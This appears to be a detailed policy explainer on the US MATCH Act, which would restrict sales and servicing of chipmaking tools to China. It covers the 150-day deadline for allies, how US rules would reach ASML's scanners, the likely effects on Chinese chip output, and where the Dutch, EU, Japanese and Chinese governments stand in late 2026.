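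Officials could also restore the ban. The substitute requires them to review the chokepoint list within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. They would have to include cryogenic etching tools if they found that China made nothing comparable in large numbers.

The text no longer mentions through-silicon via tools, which may matter more for AI chips. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of Huawei's Ascend chips, and manufacturers can't stack it without these vias. The substitute still covers all of two main entries on the American control list, which include many advanced etching and deposition machines, so some through-silicon via tools probably remain on the chokepoint list. It also keeps immersion scanners on the list by including a lithography entry without its overlay test.

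### Servicing and parts

Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. Lasers wear out, lenses get dirty and moving parts drift out of alignment. A scanner that places each layer a few nanometres off may still run but produce mostly defective chips. To prevent this, ASML and other toolmakers employ specialists and supply spare parts and software updates that Chinese factories would find hard to replace.

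The bill's definition of servicing covers practically all of this work, including repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* points out that the bill would therefore affect machines China already has. The servicing rules could be harsher than the sales ban, because China's capacity would shrink, rather than just stop growing, if it also couldn't maintain its old scanners.

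The decline would probably be gradual. If 3% of a factory's machines broke down beyond local repair every three months, 78% would still work after two years. Chinese engineers could slow the decline by stockpiling parts before the ban and taking others from broken machines.

Under the House substitute, officials would no longer have to refuse servicing. They would decide on each licence without a presumption of denial. This could make a large difference to ASML and to SMIC, but there are two complications:

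- Parts remain under the stricter policy. A technician might get a licence to repair a scanner at SMIC while the part needed for the repair did not.
- Officials would have to certify each year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied governments must treat servicing alike, or that the presumption of denial for sales applies to servicing after all.

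Congress would need to clarify the second point, since the two readings lead to very different policies.

### From committee to the defence bill

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, the select committee recommended the MATCH Act in its April report on how China acquires chips and tools. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. It also approved 21 other bills, most of them on export controls. Members adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), so the approved version differs in some respects from the substitute described here.

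By July, supporters were trying to attach export controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A measure in that bill is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own vote. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three measures aimed at China. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026) but still had to agree a final text with the Senate.

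On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because S. 4281 had gone to his committee. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add three export control bills. The most prominent was the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

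IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be left out of the defence package. Congress would then return to it in 2027. Gallego still expected enough support for tighter limits on China, so the dispute seems to be mainly about the bill's scope.

### How much Chinese output would fall

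Even if Congress passed the bill at the end of December, controls on allied companies would not have to begin until sometime between late May and late October 2027, depending on the version and the waiver. Chinese factories could use those months to stockpile tools and parts. Both House texts mention this risk and require officials to explain, before granting an extension, how they are limiting it.

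Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years. That would be true of a country starting from nothing, but SMIC already has the capacity to make hundreds of thousands of advanced wafers a year, and a sales ban would leave its machines in place.

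Output of AI processors would probably change little at first, because SMIC's advanced capacity far exceeds what Ascend production needs. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that freezing that capacity at its 2026 level would leave SMIC with a quarter less in 2027 than it would otherwise have, but still enough to make three times as many Ascend dies as Huawei needs. Output of phone chips and other products would be more likely to fall.

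The ban could affect AI sooner through memory, because CXMT has yet to carry out most of its planned expansion in high-bandwidth memory. The company could convert some existing lines from ordinary memory, but it would still need machines to connect and stack the dies.

Restricting this kind of memory could remove at most the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support in 2028. That would be a serious loss for Huawei, but it is only about a ninth of the compute that IFP expects China to have from all sources in 2027.

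Two forecasts suggest that a tool ban would matter much more in 2030 than in its first year. In Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei alone produces at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenarios for that year, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking makes the US lead in compute more than three times as large as fast growth does. Neither forecast isolates the MATCH Act's effect, and Chinese factories could also fall short for other reasons.

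Estimates of lost sales are a poor guide to how many fewer chips China would make. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and the unsigned explainer puts the three largest American toolmakers' 2025 revenue from China at about $19 billion. Much of that money would have bought machines for ordinary chips, and some of those machines would stay legal to sell.

### China's own tools

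The effect after 2028 depends largely on how quickly China can replace foreign machines. Chinese companies already make tools for most stages of chipmaking. NAURA and AMEC make etching and deposition tools, Piotech specialises in deposition, Hwatsing makes polishing machines and Kingsemi makes machines that apply the light-sensitive film. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes scanners but is far behind ASML.

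Immersion scanners are especially hard to copy because several difficult parts have to work together. The laser has to be stable, the lens has to be nearly perfect, and the table under the wafer has to move quickly and stop within a few nanometres of its target. Water has to flow between the lens and the wafer without leaving bubbles. A laboratory can get one machine to print a fine pattern long before a company can supply dozens that run day and night.

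According to the explainer, analysts expect China to replicate DUV lithography in about 2030 at the earliest. The explainer is a weak source for such an important date, and a first working machine would not replace ASML's supply. If the date is right, though, a ban starting in autumn 2027 would leave Chinese factories without new immersion scanners for at least two years.

快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports ASML's view that a forced blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking and so defeat its purpose. ASML stands to lose a great deal of business, but its argument deserves to be taken seriously because toolmakers improve their machines by watching them fail in working factories. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk expensive wafers on an unproven domestic scanner. Without ASML, it would have to use the domestic machine, and its engineers would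 help find the faults.

Supporters can reply that China was already trying hard to develop its own chipmaking tools while its companies could still buy many foreign ones. The bill would also make that development harder by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components. The House substitute tells officials to consider controls on DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic plates that hold wafers in place. A Chinese company that lost access to those parts would have to develop them as well as the machine.

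The first ban is also designed to avoid helping Chinese toolmakers more than necessary. It mainly covers machines for which China has no good substitute, so foreign companies could keep competing where Chinese tools are adequate. The second ban undermines this aim because it would deny even simple foreign machines to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which are among the largest customers for chipmaking tools in China. NAURA and its Chinese rivals would then get most of that business without foreign competition, and they could spend the income on developing machines that are harder to make.

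A narrower bill could therefore keep the ban on immersion scanners and other scarce tools while allowing sales of simple machines that Chinese companies already make well. It would let SMIC and the memory makers expand their older production more easily, which Baumgartner wants to prevent. But if the main aim is to limit China's AI chips, the narrower bill would work almost as well, because a factory can't make those chips with simple machines alone.

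## The 150-day deadline for allies

American law can stop Lam Research from selling a machine to SMIC, but the Dutch government decides what ASML may export, and the Japanese government decides what Tokyo Electron may export. The MATCH Act would therefore give allied governments a deadline, 150 days in the best-known version, to adopt controls like America's. If a country missed the deadline, BIS would have to apply American controls to that country's machines.

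### What allies would have to match

The 150 days would start when the bill became law. American officials would have to open talks with allies at once, then list the machines and Chinese factories concerned.

| Step | House bill, 2 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| List the machines and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Tell Congress how the talks are going | Day 90 | Day 120 |
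| Certify that allies have matched, or name those that haven't | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| The same, with the longest extension | Day 240 | Day 300 |

The June dates come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered as an addition to the defence bill. Allies would not know exactly what to match until they had the list, so they would have 90 days to match it under the April bill and 150 under the amendment.

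An allied government would have to adopt both the bill's ban on chokepoint tools and its ban on supplies to SMIC and the other covered factories. The June amendment keeps the House substitute's milder licensing terms.

Both versions accept other policies with "the same practical effect". The Dutch government prefers to decide case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). This provision could let it formally keep that system while rejecting almost every application.

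The deadline would probably apply to Germany too. The U.S. House bill covers any friendly country that makes chokepoint tools or their components, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers.

BIS's new export controls would apply only to countries that officials had named as not matching US controls, so a Dutch refusal would not subject Japanese exporters to them. The servicing clause has no such limit. Read literally, it would require companies from every country to get American licences for servicing if one country refused, though BIS could later lift the controls for allies that had matched. If an ally then weakened its rules, BIS would have 60 days to restore the American ones.

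The bill says officials "shall" issue the new regulations but sets no separate date for them. It also keeps an existing exemption from most court review, so supporters could not easily sue an administration that delayed. The June amendment adds that nothing in it requires the US to impose controls that allies don't match in practice. Congress probably meant to protect American toolmakers, but a reluctant administration could cite the clause as a reason to do little.

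### How American law would apply to a Dutch scanner

Suppose ASML sells an immersion scanner to a SMIC factory in Shanghai for $70 million. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, with $7 million of controlled American parts. One is the laser, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. (The prices are only for illustration.)

BIS first needs a legal basis for regulating a machine that never enters the United States. It usually has one if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value of a product bound for China. They make up only 10% of the scanner's value, so the scanner falls below that threshold. The bill would lower the threshold to zero, and the American laser alone would then give BIS a legal basis.

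The foreign direct product rule can cover a machine with no American parts. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes the rule as covering certain foreign goods that incorporate American technology, but the rule can also cover goods made with American software or technology, or in a factory whose main equipment was made using such technology. BIS used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC, whose factories contain American machines, from making chips for Huawei.

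The bill adds a test based on the chips inside a machine. It presumes that those chips were designed or produced with American technology. A scanner's control electronics contain many chips, and ASML would find it almost impossible to show that none of them had any American connection.

BIS would then check the type of machine and its destination. Because an immersion scanner is a chokepoint tool and SMIC is a covered company, ASML would need an American licence as well as a Dutch one. BIS would refuse the American licence under the April bill and almost certainly under the June amendment.

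Every spare part ASML later sent to Shanghai would go through the same tests. A visiting engineer is a harder case because the engineer might not export anything. The June amendment suggests using an existing ban on servicing goods involved in an export violation. But a scanner that ASML sold lawfully in 2024 involves no violation, so BIS would have to read that ban very broadly or find another legal basis.

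BIS could also forbid Cymer, the American supplier, from shipping lasers for machines bound for China. It would not need to claim authority over the Dutch machine, because the laser itself is exported from the United States.

If the Dutch government adopted matching controls, BIS could withdraw its own. ASML would then need only a Dutch licence, but it still would not get one.

### Why ASML would obey

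Under the 2018 export control law, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or $140 million for this scanner. Deliberate violations are crimes, and individuals who commit them can go to prison for up to 20 years. The June amendment would have BIS write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and penalties, which would make it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know.

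ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that the United States could seize a company's assets or cut it off from American technology. Losing that technology would be far worse for ASML than a fine, because without American parts it would struggle to build scanners for TSMC, Samsung or anyone else. ASML would almost certainly comply, even if the Dutch government told it that the American rule was illegitimate.

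### How earlier controls came about

The United States has usually acted first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. IO+ reports that in 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute.

After the American controls of October 2022, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September, in coordination with the United States and Japan, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) by OSW, a Polish research institute. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU at Bocconi University in Milan, says Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

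The Dutch controls took effect 329 days after the American ones, even though the governments involved were willing to negotiate. That delay is more than twice the 150-day deadline and longer than the 300 days in the June amendment.

The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is a dispute over two older ASML scanners, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States restricted them unilaterally in 2023. The Dutch government took over the licensing a year later, as the South China Morning Post reported, and China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied". Tom's Hardware reported in *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls* that ASML expected no change to its business. But the Dutch could match the US controls easily because they only had to take over an existing restriction on two models.

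In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted exports from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The June amendment lists removing such exemptions among the steps BIS could take against allies that miss the deadline.

Washington has also pressed its allies on servicing for years. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to send a delegation to the Netherlands as part of that effort. ChinaTalk says Congress now considers the allies' grace period over.

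### What the toolmakers earn in China

ASML earned €32.7 billion in revenue in 2025. IO+ puts China's share at 33%, while CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27%. The figures probably differ because IO+ counts only machine sales, while CSIS counts all revenue, including servicing. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, a commentary by Reiners (2026) for the think tank CEPA, reports that the share fell to about a fifth in 2026.

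China accounted for 27% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €8.8 billion. In October, IO+ reported an estimate that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk. ASML would lose that much only if it lost nearly all its Chinese business. This is a worst case, because the bill would still allow it to sell some simpler scanners there.

ASML's income from servicing machines in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. A 14–15% cut to 2025 revenue would be almost €5 billion, several times the servicing income. Dassen's figures probably include lost machine sales, since few factories would buy a scanner that ASML isn't allowed to repair.

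Tokyo Electron has depended on China even more, making roughly 40% of its sales there in the year to March 2025. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* puts the three largest American toolmakers' combined sales in China at $19 billion. If that figure is right, they sold nearly twice as much there as ASML did in 2025, despite the stricter American rules.

### The case for forcing allies to act

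Supporters complain mainly that allied companies fill orders that American companies must refuse. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling". *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that he threatened to act unilaterally if they did not comply. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says the current rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

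This argument works well for etching and deposition tools, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials, but not for ASML's immersion scanners, which no American company makes. For scanners, supporters have to rely on the security argument. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and Huawei's Ascend chips depend on such machines.

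A common deadline could also remove each ally's reason to wait for the others to act. If the Netherlands stopped selling immersion scanners on its own, Japan's Nikon could take some of the orders, and Beijing would have one obvious country to punish. An American order would also let allied ministers tell Beijing that they had no choice.

Opponents can reply that governments could agree on a common date without a threat, as they largely did in 2023. Supporters answer that the 2023 agreement left gaps that years of further pressure haven't closed. IO+ says the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban would affect them slowly. It also says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more defective chips within 12 to 18 months, which is why supporters care so much about servicing.

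### The case against

The Dutch government's main objection is that another country would be making its export policy. Supporters can answer that Washington is entitled to set conditions on American technology, and that companies that dislike them can buy parts elsewhere. This answer is fair when an American laser makes up a tenth of a scanner's value, but much weaker when the only American contribution is to a chip on a circuit board, because a rule that broad could cover almost any complex machine.

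China makes the same objection but has used similar methods. In October 2025, it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, and suspended them a month later.

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both restricted goods not listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on technology with military uses, so CSIS goes too far when it says they can't. It makes a better case that new controls would take both governments a lot of legislative work, and that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. If BIS can't manage detailed talks within 150 days, allies will have little chance to influence the controls before it imposes them.

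China could also retaliate, which would hurt companies far outside the chip industry. CSIS gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. When the Dutch government took control of the company in 2025, partly because of American pressure, China's response disrupted supply chains and shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands as a warning to other countries if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines. He notes that China's 2025 rare earth controls, a response to American measures, also hurt European companies.

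Supporters can point out that Beijing did little more than complain when the Dutch took over the licensing of the two older scanners. China would also hurt itself by driving away a supplier it can't yet replace. But ending servicing would harm Chinese factories much more than the 2024 change did, and Beijing would have less to lose from retaliation once ASML had stopped helping them.

Beijing could also punish ASML directly. IO+ reports that under rules China adopted this year, a foreign company could face heavy penalties if it broke a contract because of another country's sanctions. If ASML had signed a servicing contract with SMIC, honouring it could break American law, while abandoning it could break Chinese law. The American penalties would probably deter ASML more, because it could survive without Chinese customers but not without American parts.

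A slower danger for the United States is that foreign companies might remove American parts from their machines. ASML could try to buy more lasers from Japan's Gigaphoton, for example. In the short term, supporters can reasonably reply that partial changes would achieve nothing under a zero threshold, whereas under the usual 25% threshold a company can escape American control by reducing its American content a little. The test for chips would also catch most machines even if their makers replaced every American part.

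In the long run, though, engineers choosing parts for a new machine would have one more reason to avoid American suppliers. Those suppliers could lose business even if no foreign toolmaker escaped the rule completely.

CSIS also says that restrictions on CXMT and YMTC would raise costs for memory chip buyers by further reducing supply. Memory prices already rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Supporters of the bill would probably accept higher prices to keep China from controlling more of the market.

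### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least May, when *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (IO+, 2026) reported its objections. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma raised these objections with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June. The Dutch royal family has also lobbied against the bill, according to Reiners. In November, the foreign ministry called measures that extend beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December.

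The European Commission sided with the Netherlands at a meeting on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden also backed the Netherlands at the meeting, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of a POLITICO report. Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European technology companies.

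Šefčovič also defended Europe's controls as "effective", with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His defence doesn't address the American complaint, which is largely about machines that ASML sold legally. The Commission can offer to coordinate, but each member state decides its own export licences.

CSIS describes Japan's position as similar to the Dutch one. Japan has restricted its toolmakers, often discreetly, and prefers multilateral agreements to unilateral measures that would hurt its leading companies. The bill could affect Canon and Nikon as well as Tokyo Electron.

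China calls the bill an abuse of American power over other countries. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash* (2026), a 4 December state media commentary, says Washington is alienating its allies. It also cites 7 April regulations that let Beijing take countermeasures against foreign laws applied outside the countries that passed them. In October, Dassen repeated ASML's argument that restrictions would speed up China's own toolmaking.

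The Dutch government is also preparing for the bill to pass. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it became law (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He was due in Washington for further talks on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+.

The White House might be sympathetic to his request, because President Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping, and Reiners expects the administration to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law. ASML would benefit most if BIS never issued the regulations. If BIS issued them but promised not to enforce them, ASML would still take a large risk with every scanner it sold to China, since a later administration could prosecute the company for those sales.
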